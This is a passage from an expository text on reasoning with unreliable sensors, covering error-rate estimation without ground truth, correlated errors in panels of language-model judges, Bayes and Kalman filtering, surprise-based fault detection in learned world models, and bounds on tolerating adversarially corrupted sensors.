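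In Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, coherence increases confidence, other things being equal, when the sources are independent and partly reliable. Both conditions are needed. If the second witness had only repeated what the first one told him, the probability of guilt would have stayed at 50%. If both were known to be guessing, each report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of any number of such ratios is still 1. Poston's *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021) discusses proofs by several philosophers, including Bovens and Hartmann, that under certain conditions coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim.

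A sensor with its wires crossed can be worse than a randomiser, because it is wrong systematically. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for this. The agent keeps a probability for every possible accuracy from 0% to 100%, and a report multiplies the odds of the event by M/(1 − M), where M is the average accuracy that the agent expects. But the agent judges its sources by its own opinions. Suppose it gives every accuracy equal weight and hears the reservoir report. Since it thinks contamination very unlikely, its expected accuracy for the source drops from 50% to about 33%. A second report of contamination would then halve the odds of contamination. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that an agent's prior can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. After simulating both models, they argue that neither solves the underlying problem of bootstrapping knowledge from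 testimony.

### Learning error rates without the truth

An agent with three sensors on the same event can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, without ever learning whether the event happened.

Suppose a yes/no event happens half the time, and three sensors each err equally often in both directions. Let Y be +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not, and let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the sensors' readings, also +1 or −1. The product X₁Y is +1 when the first sensor is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is a₁ = 2p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the sensor's accuracy, so an accuracy of 95% gives a₁ = 0.9.

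The agent can't compute that average, because it never sees Y. It can compute the average of X₁X₂, which is the correlation between the two sensors' readings. Because Y² = 1, X₁X₂ is the same as (X₁Y)(X₂Y). If the sensors' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so the correlation c₁₂ equals a₁a₂. The other pairs give c₁₃ = a₁a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂a₃. These are three equations in three unknowns, and multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

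a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, so the pairs agree 86%, 81.5% and 78% of the time. Then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, and a₁ is the square root of that, 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for a₂ and 0.7 for a₃, so the sensors are right 95%, 90% and 85% of the time.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, used this identity to combine rough labelling rules into training data for machine learning. When there were more than three sources, they applied it to every suitable group of three and took the mean or median. Because the answer comes from a formula, their system learned the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier systems that searched for them.

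Two sensors would not be enough. In general each sensor has two unknown rates, and the frequency of the event is also unknown, so two sensors give five unknowns. The data contain only three independent numbers, because there are four combinations of readings and their frequencies add up to one. Three sensors give seven unknowns and seven numbers. Walter and Irwig describe a way to get enough numbers with only two tests. If each test has the same error rates in two populations where the disease is not equally common, there are six unknowns and six numbers. A few known answers can also make up for the missing sensor. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two language models to classify code comments, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

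### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

For events that are rare or have more than two outcomes, the usual method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addresses errors in patients' records. In one example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct ratings.

Each observer gets a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each reading for each true state. If the agent knew the true states, it could fill in the tables by counting. If it knew the tables, it could infer the true states by Bayes' rule. It knows neither, so it starts with a guess and alternates:

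1. Guess the true state of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Fill in each observer's table, and the overall frequency of each state, as if the guesses were correct. A case that is 70% likely to be positive counts as 0.7 of a positive case and 0.3 of a negative one.
3. Recompute the probability of each state k for each case. It is proportional to the frequency of k multiplied by each observer's probability of giving the reading it gave if the state is k.
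4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". Each round either raises the probability of the observed readings under the model or leaves it unchanged.

Walter and Irwig fit the same model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. By majority vote, 76 of the men, or 4.5%, had it, and the readers' hit rates came out at about 86%, 75% and 84%. After the estimates had settled, the hit rates were 76%, 64% and 75%, and the frequency was 5.4%. Bayes' rule with their final estimates gives these probabilities:

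| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | over 99.9% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| 1 only | 23 | 27% |
| 3 only | 21 | 27% |
| 2 only | 59 | 6% |
| None | 1,513 | 0.1% |

A majority vote counts every man flagged by only one reader as free of thickening. Under the model, such a man has a 27% chance of thickening if reader 1 or 3 flagged him, but only 6% if it was reader 2, who raises more false alarms. These chances add up to about 16 more men with thickening. Including them lowers the estimated hit rates, because two readers missed each of these cases. The hit rates remain very uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the condition, which is a problem with or without a gold standard.

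EM can also converge to the wrong answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the likelihood may have several peaks, which makes it hard to guarantee the quality of EM's solution. It also notes that later methods can identify the model from the joint frequencies of three observers' answers. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) proves that a faster variant of the algorithm converges to a peak, but the proof covers only starting points near that peak, which is one reason to begin with a majority vote.

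Readings alone cannot show whether the sensors are all usually right or all usually wrong, regardless of the starting point or the number of readings. If the three sensors in the earlier example were right 5%, 10% and 15% of the time instead of 95%, 90% and 85%, a₁, a₂ and a₃ would all change sign but their pairwise products would stay the same, so both sets of accuracies fit the readings equally well. Choosing between them requires outside information or an assumption. *Embroid* (2023), which uses the three-source method to improve language models' predictions, assumes that every source is better than chance, while Fu and colleagues require this only on average. A single verified case would usually be enough. If the event definitely happened and all three sensors reported it, the higher accuracies become almost a thousand times more likely relative to the lower ones. Knowing that leaks are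 rare also helps, because the lower accuracies would mean that the valve leaks at 99% of checks.

### When sensors make the same mistakes

All of this depends on conditional independence, meaning that once the true state is fixed, one sensor's error doesn't help predict another's. Suppose three sensors are each right 80% of the time, but two of them share a circuit and always give the same reading. Those two have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0.36 with the third. The three-sensor formula then rates the two copies as 100% accurate and the independent sensor as 68% accurate. Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training likewise tend to misclassify the same patients, which makes them all look more accurate and may make an observer who doesn't share their mistakes seem less skilful. In the X-ray data, they say, shared errors by readers 1 and 3 could explain why reader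 2 did worse. Three readers provide only enough numbers to estimate the unknowns, with none left to check this explanation, whereas a fourth reader would leave six.

Shared errors also make agreement between sensors weaker evidence. Two alarms at the valve made a leak 78% likely only because the two sensors' errors were independent. If their errors are identical, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance of a leak stays at 16%, as it was after the first. If the sensors copy each other at some fraction of checks and err independently at the rest, that fraction is the correlation between their errors.

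| Correlation between errors | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 361 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 125 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 76 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 26% |
| 1 | 19 | 16% |

Even a weak correlation between two sensors' false alarms makes their agreement much weaker evidence, because independent false alarms would almost never coincide. At a correlation of 0.1, two false alarms occur together nearly three times as often as they would if they were independent.

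Researchers have recently studied this problem in panels of language models that judge other models' answers. Each judge is a sensor for the quality of a text. A standard way to summarize how much the judges depend on one another is the effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's does. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is.

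In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap across four datasets. Some of the questions also divide people, but when Kohli simulated easy and hard questions separately, difficulty accounted for only a small part of the shortfall.

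Better judges don't seem to fix this. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the difference, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong whenever the key is wrong.

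The effective sample size doesn't reflect how accurate the votes are. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective sample size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier models alone. If a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average measured correlation can also fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

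### Modelling the dependence

The most direct remedy is to add the shared cause to the causal graph, as with the power surge that trips both valve sensors. When the cause is unknown, the agent can model the dependence between the sensors without specifying its cause.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from the physics of magnets that has a term for each judge and a term for each pair of judges. If the pairwise terms are the same whatever the true answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights corrected for redundancy. If they depend on the true answer, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. For example, judges might each say "yes" half the time whatever the true answer is, but mostly vote the same way, in either direction, when it is yes and split evenly when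 it is no. A single vote then carries no information, and a method that assumes independence never improves on the prior, however many judges it has. With enough judges, a rule based on how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors. The example is artificial, but the paper proves a similar result for judges who are each better than chance. The dependence-aware method also beat the classical ones on three real tasks.

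A simpler correction is possible when one observer reads the same thing repeatedly. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an AI system that examines tissue slides by having a model label many views of each one. It adapts Dawid and Skene's algorithm so that all the views of a slide together count as much as a single reading. It identified the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without any correct labels.

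Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to find hidden shared causes, such as a fondness for long answers, from the judges' scores alone. Their method separates links between particular judges from influences that affect many judges at once. One version then sorts the judges into three groups that are independent given the hidden influences, and these groups serve as the three sensors. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% across twelve benchmarks. But the scores don't show which hidden influence is quality. By default, the continuous-score version picks the one that accounts for the most shared variation, so it would pick length if length swayed the judges more than quality did. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples rated by people.

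Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set, which they use to estimate accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. With 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight fact-checking datasets, their selector chose a plain majority vote every time, so more elaborate rules are not always worth using. For the valve, a hundred random checks would find about one leak. Checking a hundred alarms instead would find about sixteen, but would give no information about leaks that every sensor missed.

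## Following a hidden state over time

A valve that is leaking at noon will probably still be leaking at one o'clock, so the noon reading is also evidence about the valve an hour later. The calculations so far mostly left out earlier checks. An agent that carries its belief from one check to the next can learn more from the same sensor, if it allows for possible changes in between.

### Predicting and correcting

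The standard method is the Bayes filter, which repeats two steps. In the prediction step, the agent takes its belief from the last check and the action it has taken since, and uses its world model to work out a belief about the present:

predicted b(s′) = sum over all s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of the old state s, a is the action and s′ is the new state. In the correction step, the agent takes the predicted belief and the new reading o, and applies Bayes' rule:

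b(s′) = P(o | s′) × predicted b(s′) / P(o)

The result is the agent's new belief, which it uses to make the next prediction. The agent can then discard the reading if the state in its model includes everything about the past that affects the future. The divisor P(o) is the probability the agent assigned to this reading before it arrived, and a very low value is a sign that something is wrong.

Suppose a tight valve has a 1% chance of starting to leak between one check and the next, and a leak lasts until someone repairs it. The valve was tight at the last inspection, so the agent predicts a 1% chance of a leak. An alarm raises this to 16%, as before. If the agent does nothing, its prediction for the next check is 17%, because the leak may have persisted or a new one may have started. A second alarm at that check would raise the probability to 79%, while silence would lower it to 1.1%.

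If the agent had sent a crew that mends nine leaks in ten, its predicted probability of a leak at the next check would have been 2.6%, and a second alarm would have raised it to 34%. The agent would draw a different conclusion from the same two alarms because sending the crew made a leak less likely before the second one.

Later readings also change what the agent should believe about the past. Engineers call this backward calculation "smoothing". After two alarms and no repair, the probability that the valve was already leaking at the first check rises from 16% to 76%. An investigator who wants to know when a leak began needs this number rather than the probability that the valve is leaking now.

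### The Kalman filter

A water level is a number, so the agent needs a probability for every possible level. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a version of the filter that makes this easy. It assumes the state changes linearly, the readings depend linearly on the state, and all the noise follows a bell curve. The agent's belief is then always a bell curve too, and its mean and variance describe it completely. The mean is the estimate, and the variance is the average squared error.

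Suppose the agent predicts that a tank stands 10 centimetres above its normal mark, with a variance of 4, and the level sensor reads 15. The agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction it moves is the gain:

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + sensor variance)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance

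| Sensor variance | Gain | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 | 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 4 / 20 = 0.2 | 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 | 3.2 |

The agent mostly follows the reading when it uses the precise sensor and mostly keeps its prediction when it uses the noisy one. In both cases the new variance is smaller than both the prediction's variance and the sensor's, because even a poor reading adds some information.

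The new variance doesn't depend on the reading. If the precise sensor had read 1,500, the agent would have moved its estimate to 1,202 and still assigned it a variance of 0.8. A Kalman filter doesn't check whether its sensors are working properly, so the agent has to add that check.

### When readings stop or come late

Suppose the level is as likely to rise as to fall, and an hour of ordinary use adds 3.2 to the variance. After a reading from the precise sensor, the variance goes from 0.8 back up to 4 by the next hour, and the cycle repeats. If the readings stop, the agent can only predict, and the variance keeps growing:

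| Hours since the last reading | Predicted variance | Standard deviation | Gain on the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 cm | 0.80 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 4.1 cm | 0.94 |
| 24 | 77.6 | 8.8 cm | 0.99 |

After a day without readings, the agent should adopt the next one almost unchanged, because its own prediction has become so unreliable. The agent also becomes less certain about the valve when it receives no messages. If none arrives for 24 hours, the probability of a leak rises from zero to 21%.

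How fast uncertainty grows depends on what the agent doesn't know. The standard deviation of the tank's estimated level grows with the square root of time, because the hourly changes partly cancel out. The lost space probe's position error grew in proportion to time, because an error in its estimated speed adds the same amount to the position error every second. These figures also assume that missing readings are unrelated to the level. If high water tends to short-circuit the sensor, a missing reading is evidence of high water, and the agent should use it to correct its estimate, as it would any other reading.

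A late reading is evidence about the state at the time the sensor took it. Suppose the precise sensor's noon reading of 15 arrives at two o'clock. The agent should go back to its stored noon prediction, correct it to 14, and predict forward to two o'clock, which gives an estimate of 14 with a variance of 7.2. If other readings had arrived in the meantime, it would also have to reapply them. An agent that mistook the late reading for a fresh one would get an estimate of 14.6 with a variance of 0.9. That estimate is close to the correct one, but the agent would treat it as accurate to within about a centimetre, when the real uncertainty is nearly three centimetres. To avoid this, the agent needs a time stamp on each reading and a record of its past beliefs.

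### What readings can ever reveal

An agent can infer some unmeasured quantities by taking more readings over time, but not others. For example, an inspection robot could be rolling along a straight pipe at a constant speed. If its position sensor reads 12 metres and then, ten seconds later, 32 metres, the agent can calculate that the speed is 2 metres per second. If the robot had only a speed sensor, the reading would stay at 2 metres per second wherever the robot had started. The agent could add up the distance travelled, but it could never work out the starting position from those readings.

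A system is observable if no two different starting states would produce the same readings over time, given the same actions. If the robot's position is p and its velocity is v, the position sensor reads p now and p + v a second later, and those two equations determine both unknowns. The speed sensor reads v both times, so its readings don't determine p.

Observability doesn't guarantee a quick or precise estimate. If each position reading had an error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, two readings ten seconds apart would give the speed to within about 0.14 metres per second, and two readings a hundred seconds apart would give it to within about 0.014. If a noisy sensor measured speed instead, the estimated position would get less certain as the errors added up.

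*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2015) gives a much more general account, covering random worlds of any kind. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. Ay and Löhr call two states of the world sensory equivalent if, for every sequence of actions the agent could take, both would give the same probabilities for every sequence of readings. The agent can never use its readings to tell such states apart. The events it could in principle distinguish are those that include both or neither of any two equivalent states.

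For the robot with only a speed sensor, all starting positions with the same speed are equivalent only if the pipe never ends. In a pipe with a wall at the far end, the agent could drive the robot forward until its speed dropped to zero and work out the starting position from the distance travelled. The sensor is the same, but the agent now has an action whose result depends on where the robot is. In Ay and Löhr's framework, an agent without sensors has no Umwelt, even if it can act, because it cannot register the effects of its actions. An agent that can only watch may still have a rich Umwelt.

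Their main example has five states and a sensor that reads 0 or 1. States 1, 4 and 5 each give either reading with equal probability, state 2 always gives 0, and state 3 always gives 1. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both of those lead to state 4. Once the system is in state 4 or 5, it stays there. An observer who knows these rules can see that state 1 differs from states 4 and 5, because the state that follows it determines the next reading. But the agent can't tell the three apart, because its readings are distributed like fair coin flips whichever of them it starts in.

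Ay and Löhr also prove that, under some technical conditions, the agent can always build a model that predicts its readings perfectly using only the distinctions available to it. In the example, the agent could treat state 1 as if it worked like state 4. A model can therefore predict readings perfectly and still be wrong about the world's mechanism.

When two possible states of the world would produce the same sensor readings, those readings can't show which one is real. An agent can still have well-founded beliefs about events its readings can't settle, such as what happens to the ship past the cosmological horizon.

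### What a surprising reading means

A filter makes a prediction before each reading, so the agent can check its sensors against its predictions. In the tank example, the reading differs from the prediction by 5. If everything works as modelled, the variance of this gap is the sum of the predicted variance and the sensor variance. With the precise sensor, the variance is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so a gap of 5 or more would occur about 2.5% of the time. With the noisy sensor, the standard deviation is 4.5 and a gap that large would occur about a quarter of the time, so the same reading is unremarkable.

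The agent can raise a fault alarm whenever the gap exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, an hourly check would give a false alarm about once every 15 days. With a threshold of five, it would give one about every 200 years but would miss smaller faults. The alarm is itself a sensor with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so when faults are rare, a large share of its alarms can be false.

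Even when the alarm correctly signals a problem, the cause may be a broken sensor, a mistaken model or a real change in the world. Suppose the reading suddenly rises by 5 centimetres because the sensor has slipped on its bracket. With a gain of 0.8, the agent's estimate quickly follows, and the gaps over the next few hours average 5, then 1, then 0.2 centimetres. A real 5-centimetre rise in the water would produce the same average gaps. After a few hours the filter predicts the readings well again in both cases, but if the sensor has slipped, every estimate of the water level is 5 centimetres too high.

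The agent needs other evidence. If the reading suddenly drops, it can weigh a broken sensor against a burst water main as it did for the reservoir, by comparing how often each happens and checking a second, independent sensor. But the second sensor can't reveal the remaining possibility, a mistake in the agent's model. If the agent didn't know about a public holiday on which everyone waters their gardens, both sensors would correctly show a low tank even though no main had burst.

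### Surprise in learned world models

Engineers can write down the equations for a tank, but nobody can do that for a camera image of a street, so researchers have tried to use the predictions of trained neural networks in the same way. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) mainly uses DreamerV2, which learns a world model from images and trains an agent inside it. At each step, DreamerV2 computes one belief about the latent state from its history alone and another from its history and the new image. These correspond to the predicted and corrected beliefs of a Bayes filter.

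Bayesian surprise is the distance between the agent's belief before a reading and its belief after. Researchers measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Bayesian surprise isn't the same as how improbable the reading was. In the tank example, the reading of 15 produces a surprise of about 2.4 if it comes from the precise sensor but only 0.14 from the noisy one, because the noisy reading hardly moves the agent's estimate.

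To avoid choosing a threshold by hand, Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the surprise with a second quantity computed by the same model. If D stands for the divergence, their test for an ordinary image is:

surprise ≤ D(full belief, belief from nothing) − D(full belief, belief from the image alone)

The right-hand side measures how much closer the model's belief is to its full belief when it has the image but no history than when it has neither. A well-trained model predicts the next state well from the history, so the surprise stays below this amount. When it doesn't, the method flags the image as novel.

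They trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot bodies, then changed the environment, for example by making the cars in a road-crossing game invisible. The method raised false alarms at no more than 1% of steps in every unchanged environment. An older method, RIQN, averaged 28% on the robot tasks and 31% on the Atari games, even with thresholds tuned for each environment. The new method detected many changes, including the invisible cars, almost at once. When the damping of a four-legged robot changed, however, the alarm came 90 to 113 steps late, and the surprise score separated changed from unchanged conditions barely better than chance. RIQN was often faster on the robot tasks, though on one of them it raised false alarms at up to 68% of steps.

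One experiment shows that surprise is hard to interpret. An agent had learned to walk from the left side of a map through a door to a goal on the right, so it had almost never seen the back of the door. The experimenters then disabled the goal and counted only contact with the fake goal as truly novel. The door had not changed, but the method kept flagging the view back through it because the agent had so little experience of that side. The method's accuracy was 49%, and it rose to 91% when the experimenters trained the agent from both sides of the map.

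In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) describe a system that treats high surprise as a sign that a sensor has failed, and stops using that sensor. The novelty detector uses the same measure to detect changes in the world.

For an agent with several sensors, the system first computes the surprise each sensor would cause by itself. It then hides the sensors one after another, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes 14 evaluations instead of the 127 needed to try every combination. During training, the system randomly hides some sensors, because otherwise a missing sensor would also cause surprise.

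An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to fall back on. The system measures how badly the world model reconstructs each image and accepts the image if the error is less than five standard deviations above normal. Otherwise, the system cleans up the image and tests it again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and relies on the model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives. Until then, the agent is in effect running a Bayes filter without the correction step, so its estimate keeps drifting.

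The team tested the multi-sensor version with DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals without hitting hazards. The driving tasks were stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. The team corrupted sensors with random noise, glare, flicker or delay. Up to five sensors failed at once, but at least one always kept working properly. They compared the surprise-based agent with an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on noisy images, and one trained with randomly hidden sensors that could not choose which to hide. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below, while the surprise-based agent's score fell only slightly and was generally the highest. Under random noise, the surprise-based agent did about as well as the agent trained on such noise.

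On the four-lane road with a single camera, the method beat the ordinary agent, a standard image filter and a model designed to ignore distractions. The share of images corrupted affected the results more than the severity of the corruption. The team also applied the method to Cosmos, a model that generates video. They corrupted 75% of the frames in a clip of a robot pouring a drink, and the method raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. The gain was largest for flicker, from 0.719 to 0.812, and smallest for blocked parts of the image, from 0.787 to 0.810.

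The choice of test for bad images matters a great deal. On the four-lane road, with 75% of images corrupted, Zollicoffer and colleagues compared two alternatives to the reconstruction error. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other was a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise. The average driving scores were:

| Test for bad images | Random noise | Colour fringing | Flicker | Glare | Blocked view |
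|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on random noise | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Bayesian surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |

The classifier did far better on the fault it had been trained to recognise and on blocked views, but failed badly on the other three. Surprise never did very well, but it avoided the worst results. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 130 and 640, so only the large differences are informative.

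Delay was the hardest fault for the multi-sensor method. Performance fell steadily on all three driving tasks as the delay grew. This makes sense because a delayed image is intact but shows the road as it was a moment earlier. Strong noise or flicker also caused sharp drops in performance, especially on the four-lane road.

Minimising surprise can also lead the agent to prefer worse sensors. If it kept whichever of the tank's level sensors caused less surprise, it would keep the noisy one, with a surprise of 0.14, and discard the precise one, with 2.4. If a main really had burst, the sensors that correctly reported the falling water would be the surprising ones.

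An agent that can't find out why a reading is surprising can still choose an action that is reasonable under every explanation. Pulling over, for example, is sensible whether the road is blocked or the camera is broken. The supplement to the conference version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a demonstration with an unfamiliar road event, such as a crash or a blockade. An agent with no special response failed every time. Ordering the agent to respond, for example by pulling over, cut the failure rate only to 63%, because the strange images also disrupted its latent state during the manoeuvre. When the agent also used the rejection method, the failure rate fell to 8%.

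### Sensors under someone else's control

Unlike glare or random noise, an attacker who controls a sensor can choose its readings to mislead the agent, for example by imitating a road, so the sensor's past error rates no longer help. The agent can instead look for a method that works whatever readings the corrupted sensors produce, as long as no more than a certain number of sensors are corrupted.

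The computer scientist Keith Marzullo described a method for combining readings from sensors that may be faulty in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990). Each sensor reports an interval, which contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The agent finds all the points that lie in at least n − f intervals and takes the smallest interval that covers them.

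Suppose three sensors report a tank's depth as 4.0–4.4 metres, 4.2–4.6 metres and 5.1–5.5 metres, and at most one is faulty. The true depth must lie in at least two of these intervals, so it is between 4.2 and 4.4 metres and the third sensor is faulty. If the third sensor had reported 4.5–4.9 metres, depths from 4.5 to 4.6 metres would also have been in two intervals, and the answer, given as a single range, would have been 4.2–4.6 metres.

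The method works well only if fewer than half the sensors can be faulty. Each end of the fused interval lies in at least n − f of the reported intervals. If f is less than half of n, the group of intervals containing one end must overlap with the group containing the other, so at least one interval contains both ends. That interval also contains the true value, which lies between the ends, so it is correct. The fused interval is therefore never wider than the widest correct one. With two sensors and one possible fault, the fused interval includes every point in either reported interval, so an attacker who controls one sensor can make it as wide as he likes.

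The same limit applies when sensors are exact. Suppose one of two exact sensors may be corrupted, and they read 4 metres and 9 metres. The depth could be 4 metres, with an attacker controlling the second sensor, or 9 metres, with the attacker controlling the first. The agent receives the same readings in both cases, so it cannot calculate which depth is correct. With 2s sensors, an attacker who controls s of them can always create such a tie. With one more sensor, at least s + 1 are uncorrupted and report the true depth, while at most s report a false one. If any one sensor would be enough on its own, the agent can therefore tolerate s corrupted sensors only if it has more than 2s in total.

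Even with many sensors, the agent may need readings over time to infer a hidden state. In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) gave the general condition for recovering the starting state of a system that changes linearly when up to s sensors are corrupted. For any two different starting states, more than 2s sensors must produce different sequences of readings when uncorrupted.

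The proof uses the same kind of tie. Suppose at most 2s sensors would respond differently to states x and y. The attacker can divide these sensors into groups A and B, with at most s in each. If the true state is x, he can make group A report as if it were y, and if the true state is y, he can make group B report as if it were x. In both cases, group A's readings fit y, group B's fit x, and the remaining sensors' readings fit both, so the agent cannot tell x from y. Conversely, if x and y can each explain the agent's readings with at most s corrupted sensors, they differ at no more than 2s sensors. So if every pair of states differs at more than 2s sensors, only one state can explain the readings.

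Shoukry and Tabuada (2016), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, require that the system remain observable after the removal of any 2s sensors, where s is the number that may be corrupted. Suppose the robot in the pipe has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and one of the three may be corrupted. Three is more than twice one, but removing both position sensors leaves only the speed sensor, which can't reveal where the robot started. One corrupted position sensor can therefore prevent the agent from working out where the robot is. If its readings are always 100 metres too high, they match those of a robot moving at the right speed from a different starting point, and the speed readings are consistent with both starting points. With three position sensors, the agent could identify the false one because the other two would agree.

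Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting for it. If two position sensors disagree by 100 metres, at least one is wrong, but the agent can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If the robot had only the false position sensor and the speed sensor, the agent couldn't detect the problem, because a robot that really was 100 metres further along could produce the same readings. An agent can detect a sensor error only if the readings don't fit any possible state of the world. For example, it could detect an attack that made the robot appear to jump back and forth, because the robot can't move that way.

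This also explains how the driving agents could cope when failed sensors outnumbered working ones. The majority bound covers the worst case, in which the false readings combine into a consistent picture of the road, and a camera image whitened by glare doesn't provide one. An attacker who replayed clean footage of an empty road would be much harder to detect. Delayed images, the fault that gave the driving agents the most trouble, are a mild version of such a replay.

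Meeting the bound can take a lot of computation. If five of twenty sensors may be corrupted, there are 15,504 ways to choose the five, and testing them one by one would take up most of an agent's time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore proposed a faster algorithm based on compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal whose entries are mostly zero from limited data. Noise also weakens the guarantee, since an attacker can hide a small error within the normal variation of the readings.

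The limit of s corrupted sensors is an assumption about the attacker, and the agent can't check it from the readings. An attacker could corrupt every sensor by exploiting a single flaw in software they all share, or by sending a crew to every station.

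## When the agent can change its own readings

An inspection robot can change its next image by turning its camera towards a damp patch or by covering the lens. In the earlier sections, the agent mostly had to accept whatever readings arrived, but real agents have some control over them. They can use this control to learn more about the world, or to make the readings suggest that things are better than they are.

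### What a reading is worth

Choosing what to observe is a normal part of acting well. *Active World-Model with 4D-Informed Retrieval for Exploration and Awareness* (Vaezpour, Javadi and Javidi, 2026) describes an agent that chooses a camera's position, direction and zoom. Its choices change which parts of the scene are visible, but not the scene itself. The agent is rewarded for the information its images provide about the true state of the scene, minus a penalty for acquiring them. Covering the lens would earn no reward, because the image would be black whatever was in front of the camera.

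The value of a reading can also be measured in money. Suppose a valve in an old part of the water network has a 30% chance of leaking at each check. A repair costs 20 and prevents all damage, and an unrepaired leak costs 100. Without a sensor, the agent should repair the valve every time, because that costs 20 and leaving it alone costs 30 on average.

The alarm from the first section has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the agent repairs the valve only when the alarm sounds, it makes repairs at 32% of checks, at an average cost of 6.4 per check. The alarm misses a leak at 1.5% of checks, which adds 1.5 to the average cost. The total is 7.9, compared with 20 without the alarm, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 12.1 per check for the alarm. A perfect sensor would be worth 14 per check.

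A reading is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. If the valve leaked at only 1% of checks, the same alarm would be worth nothing, because the agent would leave the valve alone with or without it. Even after an alarm, the agent would face only a 16% chance of losing 100, and that expected loss of 16 is less than the cost of a repair.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected utility of taking a free reading and then deciding is at least as high as that of deciding straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson with earlier versions of the argument.

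Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a short form of the proof. Let e be a possible reading, a an available act, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of the act given the reading. Then

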